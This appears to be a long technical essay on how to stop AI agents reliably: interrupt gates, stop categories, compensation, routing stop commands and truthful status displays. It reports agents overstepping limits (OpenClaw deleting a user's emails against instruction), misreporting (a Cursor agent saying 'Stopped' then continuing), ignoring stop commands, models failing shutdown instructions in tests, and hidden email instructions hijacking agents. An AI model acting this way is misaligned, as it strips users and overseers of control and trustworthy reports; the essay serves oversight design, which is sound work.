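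In the hotel example, the gate would refuse the email at 7.0 s, because the run is cancelled by then. It wouldn't stop the booking, because the phone requested permission at 5.8 s, before the user had said anything, and the gate would have released it. Khan acknowledges that the gate can't recall an action it has released once that action is in flight at an outside service. In the tests, the tool wrote its log line immediately after the release, which left almost no time for a stop to arrive, whereas a booking over a phone network leaves 0.45 s.

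This also depends on every tool going through the gate. If a developer forgets to wrap one, its effects go through unnoticed. The gate's code checker finds some of these omissions, but it misses tools called indirectly or through third-party libraries. A stronger protection is to have the operating system block the tools' network access to everything except the gate, so that a forgotten tool fails with an error on first use. Approved bookings would still need a route to the hotel, such as a relay next to the gate. Files and shared memory need separate restrictions, because a tool can change them without using the network.

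If the gate fails, wrapped tools won't run, and the agent can't book anything until the gate is back up. This is the right default for payments and bookings, though operators can expect complaints.

### Fixing the framework, or taking away the keys

Unlike an outside gate, a framework can interrupt a coroutine and reject unsafe combinations before a program runs, as OpenAI's kit does with timeouts. Interrupting a coroutine frees the machine for other work, whereas the gate lets abandoned work run until its next permission check. *Agentao* (2026) describes an agent runtime that passes cancellation requests to the tools that support them and records an ending for every call it has started. The runtime also gives the model an explicit result for each cancelled call, with an instruction not to attempt the same thing by other means.

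But such fixes work only to the extent that the tools cooperate, and each framework needs its own. Khan argues that the check belongs outside the framework because the framework's scheduling failed, but his reasoning doesn't quite require this. A framework that runs tools in parallel can make consequential ones wait their turn, let some run despite the pause, or check each one when it takes effect, and he acknowledges that this check could be inside the framework. The case for an outside gate is practical, since an operator who runs three frameworks can install one gate today and keep it through every update. The operator can also use both approaches, because interrupting the code saves work and the gate catches whatever the interruption missed.

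Another option is to revoke the credentials or permissions that a tool needs. In the system that Zhan and colleagues built, a program on each site holds these instead of the agents and carries out the agents' actions, so it can withdraw a permission without an agent's cooperation. The program checks each registered action again just before passing it to the device, and takes a lock while it does so. A stop command needs the same lock, so the stop and the action can't overlap. If the stop gets the lock first, the program refuses the action. This makes a late effect less likely than checking only at the time of the request, but the program can't recall a command that the device already has.

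A smart-home test shows that the effect of a stop depends on which permission is withdrawn. A planning agent had distributed a schedule with an error in it, and an assistant that had read the schedule was about to send wrong commands to a lamp. Blocking the schedule at its source came too late, and 13 wrong commands got through per run. Blocking every device command stopped them, but also stopped all 10 commands from a separate automation agent that was not involved in the error. Withdrawing only the assistant's permission to control the lamp stopped the wrong commands without affecting the automation agent. The assistant also kept answering its users, although many of its answers still relied on the faulty schedule.

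Revoking a company's single password for a booking service would be more like blocking every device, because it would stop every agent that uses the password from making bookings. Like a cancel message, it can also arrive too late. If the service checked the password when the request arrived, revoking it at 6.3 s does not undo a booking made at 6.25 s, and the agent no longer has the access it needs to cancel the room.

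## Should a stop cut work off at once or bring it to a safe state?

Suppose an agent is moving $500 between accounts at two banks. It has withdrawn the money from the first bank and is about to pay it into the second when the user says "stop". If the harness halts everything immediately, no further payment goes out, but the $500 is in neither account. If the harness lets the agent finish, the agent makes a payment after the user told it to stop.

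A database migration, which changes how a database stores its records, has the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose an agent is splitting a million customers' names into first names and surnames. If it is halted immediately after 400,000, the other 600,000 records stay in the old form. A program written for only one form will fail on records in the other.

### The case for each kind of stop

The person who presses Stop may have information that the agent lacks, for example that it is changing the real customer database instead of a test copy. A "clean finish" would then ruin the remaining 600,000 records. The agent's definition of a safe state also comes from the plan that has just gone wrong. An immediate halt doesn't rely on that plan, so it can work on an agent that is malfunctioning or under an attacker's control. It is also easier to test, because a graceful halt needs a correct ending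 for every step the user might interrupt.

The case for a graceful halt is that half-finished work can be worse than either finishing or never starting. Pulumi, a tool for setting up and changing cloud servers, has a command that cancels a running update. Its documentation calls this "very dangerous" because cancelling while an operation is pending may leave the servers in an inconsistent state. A user who stops an agent only because they have thought of a better way to store names would rather wait two seconds than end up with a broken database.

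Cutting work off at once is better than bringing it to a safe state when the agent would do more harm while winding down than would come from having to repair the half-finished state. The harm done while winding down is the harm per second multiplied by the number of seconds the wind-down takes.

Suppose the agent changes records in batches of 10,000, a batch takes 2 seconds (*t*), and repairing a half-written batch costs $100 (*D*). If this is the wrong database and each changed record costs 10 cents to restore, finishing a batch could cost up to $1,000, so the harness should cut the work off. If it is the right database, *r* is zero and the harness should finish the batch. Developers can estimate *t* and *D* in advance, but often only the user knows *r*, so it makes sense to offer both an ordinary control that winds the work down and an emergency one that cuts it off.

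Developers can also reduce the conflict. Most databases support transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. If each batch is a transaction, the database automatically discards any batch that is unfinished when the harness cuts the connection. The customer program still has to read both forms of name until somebody finishes or reverses the migration. This method doesn't work for the transfer because the two banks don't share a database.

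### How machines stop

Engineers who build industrial machines have standard terms for this choice. IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which differ in what happens to the power supply of the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine). Schneider Electric, a maker of industrial controls, gives the definitions of categories 0 and 1, and wenglor's *Stop Category* covers all three.

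| Category | What happens in a machine | Closest equivalent in an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once, and the stop is uncontrolled | Kill the agent's processes and withdraw its permissions |
| 1 | The machine uses its power to stop under control, then the power goes off | Start nothing new, bring the current step to a safe point, then do the same as in category 0 |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | Pause, with the session and its permissions intact |

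Cutting the power at once has a drawback even in a robot arm. According to ManualsLib's *Glossaries*, a page from a robot manual, the arm may leave its programmed path in this kind of stop, called category 0, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on its path and cuts the power after one second or once the robot is standing still. ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*, from the manual for another robot controller, gives category 1 as the default for one of that controller's safety inputs, also with a limit of about one second.

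Agent developers should copy the time limit, for the same reason that programs wait only a few seconds between SIGTERM and SIGKILL. The limit also has to be long enough for the work. If a batch takes two seconds and the limit is one second, a controlled stop can still cut the batch off partway through.

wenglor adds that categories 0 and 1 are suitable for a shutdown in an emergency, but category 2 isn't. By the same reasoning, pausing an agent while it keeps its passwords is fine for a user who wants to think, and a poor response to an agent that is deleting the wrong files.

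### An agent's effects run on other people's power

The comparison fails on the most important point, which is whether an immediate cutoff stops the action. A robot needs power to move, but the hotel booking runs on the booking service's computers, so it would commit at 6.25 s even if the user killed the assistant at 6.0 s.

Machines keep moving for a while after some stops, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts down. Friction brings the machine to rest, and an engineer can measure how long that takes. An agent's requests have no comparable limit. For example, an email that the agent has scheduled with an outside mail service may still go out the next morning.

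A machine is also usually safe once it stops, but the $500 transfer is least safe when stopped partway. After a category 0 stop, the agent no longer has access to the banks, so a person or a separate program must complete the transfer or return the money, and needs enough permission to do so.

### Sagas and compensation

Database researchers dealt with half-finished work long before there were AI agents. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses transactions that run so long that they hold up shorter ones. It proposes splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other work can run in between. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions amend the steps that did.

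A trip makes a good example, and Sookocheff, in *fault tolerance and data consistency using distributed sagas*, uses one with a car, a flight and a hotel. Each booking *T* comes with a compensating action *C* that cancels it. If the hotel booking fails after the other two have succeeded, the system can work backwards:

```
book car (T1)  ->  book flight (T2)  ->  book hotel (T3) fails
               ->  cancel flight (C2)  ->  cancel car (C1)
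```

An immediate halt can leave a trip with only its first two bookings made, which is not an ending that a saga permits. To reach a permitted ending, the system has to finish the trip or cancel those two bookings, and both involve new actions after the stop.

Compensation may not produce the state that would have existed without the original action either, according to *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*. One reason is that it leaves in place whatever others have done in response to that action. If the assistant books the last room and cancels it an hour later, the room is free again, but a guest whom the hotel turned away in the meantime has gone elsewhere.

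### What can be undone, and at what price

Zhai and colleagues apply these ideas to AI agents. They sort actions into four classes and, in their main proposition, give the cost for each class when an action conflicts with a new user instruction.

| Class | Definition | Example | Cost if the action conflicts with a new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading a file | None |
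| Reversible (R) | Has an exact inverse | Creating a file | The cost of the inverse, usually small |
| Compensable (K) | Has no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable | Booking a ticket that can be cancelled for a fee | Always more than zero |
| Irreversible (X) | Has no compensation, or only at a prohibitive cost | Deleting the only copy of some data | The agent can't fully meet the new instruction |

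"Idempotent" has a narrower meaning here than in "idempotency key", because a booking request with such a key still books a room.

The proposition follows directly from the definitions. It implies that once an agent has taken a compensable action that conflicts with what the user now wants, a better model can't remove the burden of compensating for it. A developer can reduce that burden beforehand by choosing tools that allow cancellation and by leaving irreversible steps until last.

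Zhai and colleagues also define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of its available tools that are idempotent or reversible. They conclude that a run of *n* actions contains, on average, at least (1 − ρ) × *n* actions with an unavoidable cost. That holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. The hotel assistant has a train search (I), a booking tool (K) and an email tool (K), so ρ is one third, and the formula predicts at least 6.7 such actions in a run of ten. If the assistant searches for trains nine times and books one room, only one action has an unavoidable cost.

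### How far back should an agent go?

Zhai and colleagues propose the earliest-conflict rule for deciding how much work an agent should discard when its instruction changes. The agent finds the first compensable or irreversible action that no longer fits the instruction, keeps everything before it, undoes the rest as far as possible, and plans again from there. If the conflict is at step *i*, the agent returns to step *i* − 1.

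They prove that this is the cheapest point to return to under three assumptions:

1. Only compensable and irreversible actions determine whether the earlier work still fits.
2. Going back further never makes compensation cheaper.
3. Going back further never reduces the amount of wasted work.

The proof compares only plans that keep every step up to some point and discard every later step. Suppose an agent searches for hotels, drafts an itinerary, books the Grand and then books a train. The user objects that the Grand is too expensive. The conflict is at step 3, so the rule keeps the search and the draft and cancels both bookings. It cancels the train, which the user still wants, because the published algorithm doesn't check whether later bookings still fit. Cancelling only the hotel would discard less work, but that option isn't among the plans the proof compares.

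The algorithm also undoes actions in the order the agent took them, but reversal normally has to start with the most recent action. If an agent created a folder and then a file inside it, deleting the folder first either fails or removes the file as well.

Zhai and colleagues tested the rule on StreamBench, their set of three simulated jobs (planning an event, arranging a trip and publishing a report). In each run, a new instruction arrives just after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and contradicts it. The main test had 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, 144 for each of seven methods. Another copy of a DeepSeek model scored the results from 1 to 5. Five of the methods show the main pattern:

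| Response to the new instruction | Quality | Wasted steps per run |
|---|---|---|
| The agent knew of it from the start | 3.79 | 0 |
| Undo everything and restart | 3.17 | 11.41 |
| Earliest-conflict rule | 3.07 | 0.78 |
| Carry on under the new instruction and undo nothing | 2.78 | 0 |
| Ignore it | 1.99 | 0 |

A full restart wasted 14.6 times as many steps as the rule, and the difference in quality was too small to distinguish from chance. However, the test favours the rule because the new instruction always arrives before the agent has built anything on the conflicting action, so there is usually only one action to undo. The rule also used about 17% more tokens than a restart, so it didn't save computation.

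The evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on saved steps. When the user withdrew a requirement, the change in the test closest to a stop, restarting scored 3.46 and the rule scored 2.94. With a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the rule scored 2.07, restarting scored 2.48, and ignoring the user scored 2.08. All the tools were simulated, so no hotel charged a fee or refused a cancellation.

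### Why undoing needs its own consent

The four classes show what the user of the hotel assistant could still ask for after saying "stop".

| Action | Class | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Train search | Idempotent | End it; there is nothing to undo |
| Email, before 7.0 s | No effect yet | Delete it from the queue |
| Email, after 7.0 s | Compensable | Send a correction |
| Booking that can be cancelled for $80 | Compensable | Cancel it and pay the fee |
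| Booking of a non-refundable room | Irreversible | Use the room or lose the money |

The same booking tool appears in two classes because its class depends on the terms of the room, so a developer can't rely on a single label for it. Splitting the tool in two helps. In StreamBench's trip, booking a hotel is compensable and paying for it is irreversible, so a stop that arrives between the two steps can still prevent the payment.

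When the booking commits at 6.25 s, the assistant shouldn't cancel the room just because the user said "stop". Cancelling is a new action that costs $80, and the user may only have wanted silence. If that was the last room at the price, the user can't get it back, so the cancellation would be harder to reverse than the booking. The earliest-conflict rule doesn't settle whether to cancel, because it needs a new instruction to compare with the old work, and "stop" doesn't tell the agent what the user wants instead.

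The assistant should stop, report that the room is booked, and ask whether to cancel it for $80. But the user may have put the phone away, and a free cancellation period may run out before they answer. For the $500 transfer, waiting leaves the money partway between accounts. Users can deal with such cases by authorising a specific repair when they approve the task, such as "If this stops halfway, return the money to the first account." A similar instruction for a booking could include a limit on the cancellation fee.

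Automatic undo is easier to justify for reversible actions, such as creating a temporary file. But the file may be evidence of what made the user press Stop, so the agent should still ask before deleting it.

Some software combines the two requests. RubyDoc.info's *Ufo::Cancel* shows the code for the cancel command of a tool that deploys programs to Amazon's cloud. The command cancels the update if the tool is updating an existing set of cloud resources, and deletes the set if the tool is still creating it. On the fuel-dev mailing list, a participant discussing another deployment tool describes keeping the choices separate. An interrupted deployment would wait in an intermediate state, with its settings locked, until the user either reset it or continued.

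### "Cancel" or "Stop" on the button

Interface designers conventionally use button labels to tell users which of these they will get. Microsoft's *Windows 7 Dialog Boxes (Design basics)* tells developers to label a button "Cancel" if it returns everything to its previous state with no side effects, and "Stop" if it leaves partly completed work in place. The label can change from "Cancel" to "Stop" during an operation, once the previous state can no longer be restored. *Allowing Interruptions*, from a set of guidelines for desktop applications, makes the same distinction.

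In the hotel example, the button could read "Cancel" until the phone sends the booking request at 5.8 s. It should then change to "Stop" because the phone may no longer be able to prevent the booking, even though the booking doesn't commit until 6.25 s.

SSW's *Long Process*, a rule from a software consultancy, departs from the convention and recommends "Cancel" in every case, because users may take "Stop" to mean "Pause". That is a fair point, but "Cancel" is also ambiguous when the work is a booking, since it could refer to the assistant's work or to the reservation. Microsoft's *Command Buttons in Windows 7* advises renaming the button when several actions are pending and it is unclear which one "Cancel" would end. Two buttons, "Stop the assistant" and "Cancel the room ($80)", would avoid both problems.

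Microsoft marks both Windows 7 guides as not updated for later versions. Its newer *Progress bar* guidance calls for a "Close" button when a task can be cancelled, whereas in the older guide "Close" leaves existing side effects in place. Designers therefore can't expect users to know the convention, and a label that names the action and its consequences is safer than any single word.

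## Should the stop command pass through the model?

A button's label can name its effect, but the user in the hotel example only says a word, and people who run an agent from a chat app may have only a text box. Either the model or the harness has to recognise "stop" as a command and act on it. The model receives "stop" as one more message in the conversation, while the harness acts on it without going through the model.

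```
# through the model
on the message "stop":
    add it to the conversation
    wait for the running tool to return
    send the conversation to the model
    carry out whatever the model asks for next

# around the model
on the message "stop":
    block new side effects
    cancel the run
```

Some products use both routes, and the wording of a message determines which one it takes. The user can't see which route that will be.

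### How a message to the model goes wrong

A model does nothing between queries. If the user types "stop" while a tool is running, the model can't process the command until the harness next queries it, which is usually after the tool returns. Suppose that in the hotel example the booking service's reply arrives at 6.5 s and the model needs 1.2 s to respond. Its response is ready at 7.7 s, but the email went out at 7.0 s, so even a correct response comes 0.7 s too late to stop it.

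The wait can be much longer if the tool is stuck. In *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu describes this in Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. While the agent was running a command, the user typed a request to stop the command. Antigravity held the request back with the notice "Executor has not processed the previous input yet", so the request was waiting for the same command it was meant to stop. The user found no working Stop button either. A forum reply advises restarting the whole application to kill its processes, or waiting for a 30-second timeout. This is a single report, but the person who replied accepted that interrupts weren't getting through.

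A stop message that reaches the model may be outweighed by the rest of the prompt. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, a message sent during a run is by default "steered" into that run at the next model boundary, according to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. The prompt then contains a long task, many tool results and one short objection. The model may take "do not do that" as a complaint about the last command and look for another way to reach the same goal.

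The model may also agree to stop and then carry on. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a support staff member notes that the agent wrote "Stopped. Waiting for your next instruction." and immediately started looking for Python cache files, which the staff member calls a critical bug. But the user had also pressed the stop and cancel buttons, and those didn't work either, so a control that bypasses the model still has to reach the commands in the terminal.

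The last problem is that an instruction in the conversation can disappear. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a conversation approaches that limit, many harnesses replace the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this to JPEG compression, which saves space by discarding detail. If the summary leaves out "don't delete anything yet", the model continues without that instruction. A harness that records a stop as a setting, such as "run 12: cancelled", avoids this problem because compaction changes only the conversation.

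### Summer Yue's inbox

The best-known case happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment and safety at Meta. She ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home and gave it instructions from her phone. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from an inbox and added, "don't action until I tell you to", but it started deleting anyway. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote on X. The post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Ahmed's (2026) Fortune column, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

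Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes the screenshot, which shows four messages she sent in about three minutes while the agent ran one command after another to clear out old mail. One command included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

Yue had to run to the Mac mini to stop the agent. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes her later message to the agent, in which she wrote that she couldn't get it to stop until she "killed all the processes on the host". That is close to a category 0 stop, and it worked because the agent's commands came from a machine she could reach. The agent's reply mentions hundreds of emails trashed or archived, fewer than the "entire inbox" that a speaker at Mobile World Congress described a few days later.

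Yue says her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her original instruction. The same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She called it a "rookie mistake", but she wasn't certain of the whole cause. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find beforehand but may have missed one.

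Compaction explains why the agent started deleting without permission, but not why four messages failed to stop it, since those were new. They more likely failed because OpenClaw's existing stop command, which bypassed the model, worked only if the whole message was "/stop" or one of six words: "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" or "interrupt". OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from the days after the incident, shows the old list and a longer new one. The developers then added another phrase, according to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026).

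| Yue's message | Time | Stops the agent under the old list? | After the first change? | In the release notes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing" | 6:00 | No | No | No |
| "Do not do that" | 6:01 | No | No | Yes |
| "Stop don't do anything" | 6:02 | No | Yes | Yes |
| "STOP OPENCLAW" | 6:03 | No | Yes | Yes |

If she was running a version with the old list, her last message didn't match it because it had one extra word. Even "Stop!" would have failed, because the code didn't yet ignore punctuation. Someone replied to her on X that a plain "stop" would have ended the run. PC Gamer's *Meta AI safety director watched OpenClaw AI 'speedrun' deleting her inbox* (2026) finds it odd that she never tried the word alone, and acknowledges that the story might not be real. But people in a hurry don't choose their words to suit a list they have never seen,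 and it is natural to add the name of the thing they are shouting at.

The incident is weak evidence that a model will disobey an order to stop, because nobody has established whether the model had processed any of the four messages when it issued the next command. It is much better evidence of a routing problem, since a working stop control existed and none of the four messages reached it.

The agent's own remedy was to write a rule into its memory file requiring it to show the plan and get approval before acting. Tom's Hardware notes that text in that file survives compaction, so the rule won't vanish in the same way, but it still depends on the model following it. The developers' list of stop phrases is a firmer remedy, but it can't be complete, and the current list doesn't include "Stop deleting my emails".

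The developers had a reason to match stop phrases strictly. Their first change included a test that "do not do that" must not stop the agent, presumably because people also say it about a single step. Matching any message that contains "stop" would catch "don't stop until you've finished". The current documentation no longer lists "wait", which can easily mean "pause". To stop background processes, OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to run a kill command, so those requests still go through the model.

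### What tests of interrupted models measure

Two studies are relevant to how well a model handles a message that reaches it in time, though both are easy to mistake for studies of stopping.

InterruptBench, the benchmark in *When Users Change Their Mind*, has 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a shop, a forum and a map. The researchers let the agent run on an incomplete or mistaken request. They then replay 60% of that run, insert a message from the user, and let the agent continue. The message adds a requirement, corrects a mistake (revision), or withdraws a detail (retraction). The agent succeeds only if the result fits the user's final wishes.

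The paper's counts for additions show how much the message helped:

| Model | Tasks completed without the message | With the message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 of 165 | 91 of 165 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 | 73 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 63 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 19 | 49 |
| Qwen3 | 14 | 44 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 14 | 36 |

The best model still failed on almost half the tasks after getting the information it needed. Some of these failures happened because web tasks are hard, not because of the interruption. Most of the adaptation came within about ten actions of the message, and the success rate then levelled off.

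Success on revisions depended almost completely on the message, and most models that never got it scored near zero. On retractions, agents that never got the message did notably better than in the other two scenarios, so the message made less difference to scores and mainly helped agents finish sooner.

InterruptBench's results on retractions don't show that an agent will handle a stop command, because its retractions remove a detail and leave the task in place. Suppose a user asks for boots with free delivery, then says that delivery doesn't matter. An agent that misses the second message may still buy a suitable pair. If the second message cancels the purchase instead, an agent that misses it will always get the task wrong.

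The second study, *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupts a model's reasoning at set points between 10% and 90% of its length. It tests two kinds of time pressure, in addition to the changes to the problem described earlier.

The hard interrupt closes the reasoning section. Accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning the model had been allowed, but after an early cut, models often went on reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its usual length. A soft interrupt sends the model a request to hurry. Models generally wrote less, but on the harder problems they sometimes dropped their reasoning altogether and gave a wrong answer. When the interruption came 30% of the way through the reasoning, this "panic" accounted for over 90% of the new errors.

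The hard interrupt shows the risk of stopping one channel at a time. When it closed the reasoning section, the model continued reasoning in the section that was still open. To prevent further output, a harness has to stop token generation.

Both studies measure how well a model adapts to an interruption, not whether side effects halt. The reasoning study uses no tools. InterruptBench inserts its message between two actions, so the message never waits behind a running action. The InterruptBench paper calls these interruptions "informational", meaning they don't reset anything or invalidate earlier progress. Newer models may well score higher on both, but even a higher-scoring model couldn't have responded to a message still waiting in Antigravity's queue.

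Some models have also failed to comply with shutdown instructions in tests. These failures and the delays are enough reason not to make a stop depend on the model's next output.

### What the model can do that a word list can't

The harness can act fast, but it has little information about what the user meant. A user who says "Stop, I know the address" is asking for silence. One who says "Stop, that's the wrong hotel" is objecting to the booking and probably not to the train search. A word list treats both as ordinary messages, while a rule that fires on the first word halts everything in both cases. The model has the conversation, so it can usually tell the two requests apart.

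If three jobs are running and the user says "forget it", the model can also ask which ones to stop. Asking takes a few seconds, while a wrong guess could lose an hour of work or leave the user with an unwanted room booking.

The model can also match a description to a task. ClawHub's *Feishu Task Control* is an add-on that lets OpenClaw's model list the background tasks started from a chat in Feishu, a workplace chat app, and stop one or all of them. OpenClaw also has typed commands for this, such as `/subagents kill` followed by a number. The command is more dependable if the user knows the number. The model is better for a user who wants to end "the one about the trains", provided it has a tool for this. Bob's telephone agent at first had no such tool.

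OpenClaw's "interrupt" mode aborts the current run and starts a fresh one whenever a new message arrives, without interpreting the message. That would have ended Yue's run at 6:00, when she only asked what was going on. It would also end a two-hour job if the user typed "thanks, looks good so far".

Relying on the model to handle a stop command is risky because the model may be the part that has gone wrong, which would make it a poor judge of whether the user really meant "stop". Its context may lack the user's earlier instructions, as happened with Yue's agent by her account, or it may contain an attacker's. Tom's Hardware reports a warning from readers that an email in an inbox can carry hidden instructions, which the agent then follows.

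### Hold first, then interpret

A stop command works best when the harness acts on it first and the model second. The harness suspends new side effects as soon as it detects a possible stop, and the model then helps determine what the stop should cover.

```
on anything that may be a stop:
    hold all new side effects                  # the harness, at once
    if it came from a control with a defined scope:
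        cancel that scope
    else:
        give the model the user's words and the list of current work
        the model proposes a scope, or asks the user
        cancel what is inside the scope, release the rest
```

In the hotel example, the harness holds the email from 6.0 s, and the model finishes interpreting the command at 7.7 s, as before. If the user only wanted quiet, the email goes out 0.7 s late, a delay too short to notice. If the user wanted to abandon the trip, the harness deletes the email. If the model can't tell, it asks on the screen, and the harness holds the email until the user answers. The train search can continue throughout, since it changes nothing outside the agent.

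The harness can enforce the hold with a gate like Khan's, but the gate can't stop calls already in flight. For those, the harness can either send a cancel immediately, which can't be undone if the user only wanted silence, or wait for the model, which will usually decide too late. The developer should choose between these for each tool in advance. For the hotel booking, a bare "stop" surely means "abandon this task" more often than the 5% limit calculated earlier, so the harness should send the cancel immediately.

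This arrangement also allows a much looser standard for holding a run than for cancelling it. Cancelling a run wrongly is a serious mistake, so a strict list like OpenClaw's makes sense there. A hold only causes a delay, so any message containing "stop", "don't" or "no" can trigger one, as can several short messages in a row during a run. Under this rule, "Do not do that" at 6:01 would have suspended the agent's next delete command. The emails it had already trashed would have stayed in the trash, but the model could then have prompted Yue for instructions before doing anything more.

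Whether the model may end a hold should depend on the action being held. The model can safely release a reversible action, such as creating a file. For a payment or a mass deletion, the harness should require an answer from the user, because a confused or hijacked model could otherwise release the action the user was trying to prevent.

Voice agents need one exception, because speech detection also fires on coughs, and a hold that only an answer can lift would block the agent several times in a noisy call. In these agents, the hold can lapse once the speech recogniser has found no words, or only an "mm-hm". A hold that began with a recognised "stop" should stay until the model or the user has settled what it meant, even if the user has put the phone away and the email to the team is delayed until the next morning or never sent.

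## When may a system say that it has stopped, and how can that be checked?

While the harness holds the email and waits for an answer, the phone has to show the user a status other than "Stopped", because the email could still go out. A system may report that it has stopped only when it has reached quiescence, meaning that nothing in the cancellation scope is running, queued or able to cause a further side effect.

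The words "able to cause" cover work that is easy to overlook. A retry timer set for 60 seconds isn't running or in the queue, but it will send the booking again when it fires. A job saved to disk may start again when the harness restarts. A booking request delayed in the network can still reach the hotel after every program on the phone has ended.

A system can be quiescent even if its actions have already had effects. For example, an assistant has stopped once all work has ended, even if the hotel has already booked the room.

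### Why asking each worker once is not enough

Suppose the harness checks for quiescence by polling each part of the agent in turn. At 6.40 s the main agent reports that it is idle, because it is waiting for the train search. At 6.41 s the search finishes and sends its result to the main agent. At 6.42 s the search reports that it is idle too. Both reports were true when the harness received them, but the main agent is now working on the train results.

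The harness avoids most of this by blocking new work before it polls the workers. If the workers can still send each other messages, each should also report how many it has sent and received. The harness can then report quiescence when every worker is idle, the total sent equals the total received, and a second poll returns the same totals. In this example, the workers report one message sent and none received, so the harness has to poll again.

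### Five states that a display needs

| State | What the system knows | What puts the display in this state |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Work is under way and nobody has asked for a stop | The start of the task |
| Stop requested | The user has pressed the control, but the harness hasn't confirmed that it received the request | The click |
| Stopping | The harness has blocked new work and is waiting for the rest to end | A receipt from the harness |
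| Stopped | All work in the scope has ended, and every call already sent has a known result | Confirmation from every worker, and the results of the calls |
| Stopped, outcome unknown | The agent's own work has ended, but at least one call has no known result | A time limit |

The "stop requested" state normally lasts a fraction of a second. If the agent runs on a server and the user's phone is in a tunnel, the state may last for minutes, during which the agent keeps working at full speed. The user should be able to see that the agent is still working.

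In the last state, the system hasn't established that nothing is still running or in transit, because a missing booking request could still arrive. The display should therefore name the booking call rather than just show "Stopped?". The state ends when a status query to the booking service establishes what happened to the request.

If the task had already finished when the stop arrived, the display should read "Finished". A user who sees "Stopped" may assume that part of the work is missing and do it again.

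### How a false "stopped" arises

The simplest way to get this wrong is to change the display when the user clicks:

```
# false
on click:
    show "Stopped"
    send the cancel request

# truthful
on click:
    show "Stop requested"
    send the cancel request
on a receipt from the harness:
    show "Stopping", with the work still open
when all work has ended and every call has a result:
    show "Stopped", with the effects that landed
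at the time limit, if all work has ended but a call has no result:
    show "Stopped, outcome unknown", with that call
```

A display that says "Stopped" as soon as the user presses the button would look the same if the cancel request never left the phone. Developers understandably write it this way because a button that doesn't react looks broken, and people press it again. Showing "Stop requested" instead gives equally fast feedback and is accurate.

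The same error can happen later in the chain if the software takes an acknowledgement to mean that the work has stopped. *Tasks*, the MCP extension for long jobs, requires a server to acknowledge a cancel request but doesn't require it to stop the work, so an interface that shows "Stopped" on that acknowledgement may be wrong. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion piece about defence, describes a more serious hypothetical case. An operator suspends a logistics system's authority to redirect shipments, and the main interface acknowledges the order, but a delegated agent keeps changing shipments through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them safely.

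### What the hotel assistant should show

Suppose the user's "stop" covers the whole trip. The harness deletes the email at 6.0 s and tells the train search to end. The search confirms at 6.4 s that it has ended. The booking service's reply arrives at 6.5 s, as before.

| Time | What the harness knows | What the phone should show |
|---|---|---|
| 6.2 s | The email is gone, the search is ending, and the booking has no reply yet | "Stopping. I can't tell yet whether you have a hotel room. The email to your team won't go out." |
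| 6.5 s | The search has ended, and the hotel has confirmed the booking | "Stopped. The hotel confirmed your room before I could cancel it. Cancelling now costs $80. I didn't send the email." |
| 11 s, if no reply ever came | The search has ended, and the booking's result is unknown | "Stopped, but I don't know whether you have a hotel room. Please don't book another one yet." |

At 6.2 s, the system can say "I can't tell yet", which stays true until the reply arrives. "You don't have a room" would be true at that moment but false 50 milliseconds later. "The booking may still go through" would be wrong from 6.25 s, when the booking has already gone through.

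The user may have put the phone away at 6.2 s, so the 6.5 s message should also arrive as a notification. It is about a room the user may have to pay for.

### Work that continued after Stop

Public evidence of false stops comes mainly from user forums. A thread on Cursor's forum, *Stopped Chats Continue to Use Tokens and Try to Access Resources*, follows one such fault from February to at least May 2026.

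Leland Hepworth started a job in a new chat in Cursor 2.4.27, saw that Cursor had picked the wrong model, and pressed Stop. The prompt went back into the input box and the Stop button turned back into a submit button, so the chat looked stopped. By then it had used about 20,000 tokens. When Hepworth returned later, the chat contained attempts to fetch web pages and a request to run a terminal command, and its usage had grown to about 600,000 tokens. No files had changed. Hepworth typed "stop" as a new prompt and usage stopped growing, though Hepworth couldn't tell whether the prompt was the reason.

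A forum member replied that this was a bug and added, "Stop should fully stop execution, not just reset the UI." The member is apparently deanrie, whom Hepworth addresses in answering the reply. deanrie mentions forwarding reports to the team and so probably works for Cursor, but the thread gives no job title.

Three days later it happened again. Hepworth stopped the chat, closed its tab and watched the agent's token usage climb. It used more tokens than the agent that later completed the same job. Hepworth suspects that the stopped agent had lost access to its tools and kept trying to work around this.

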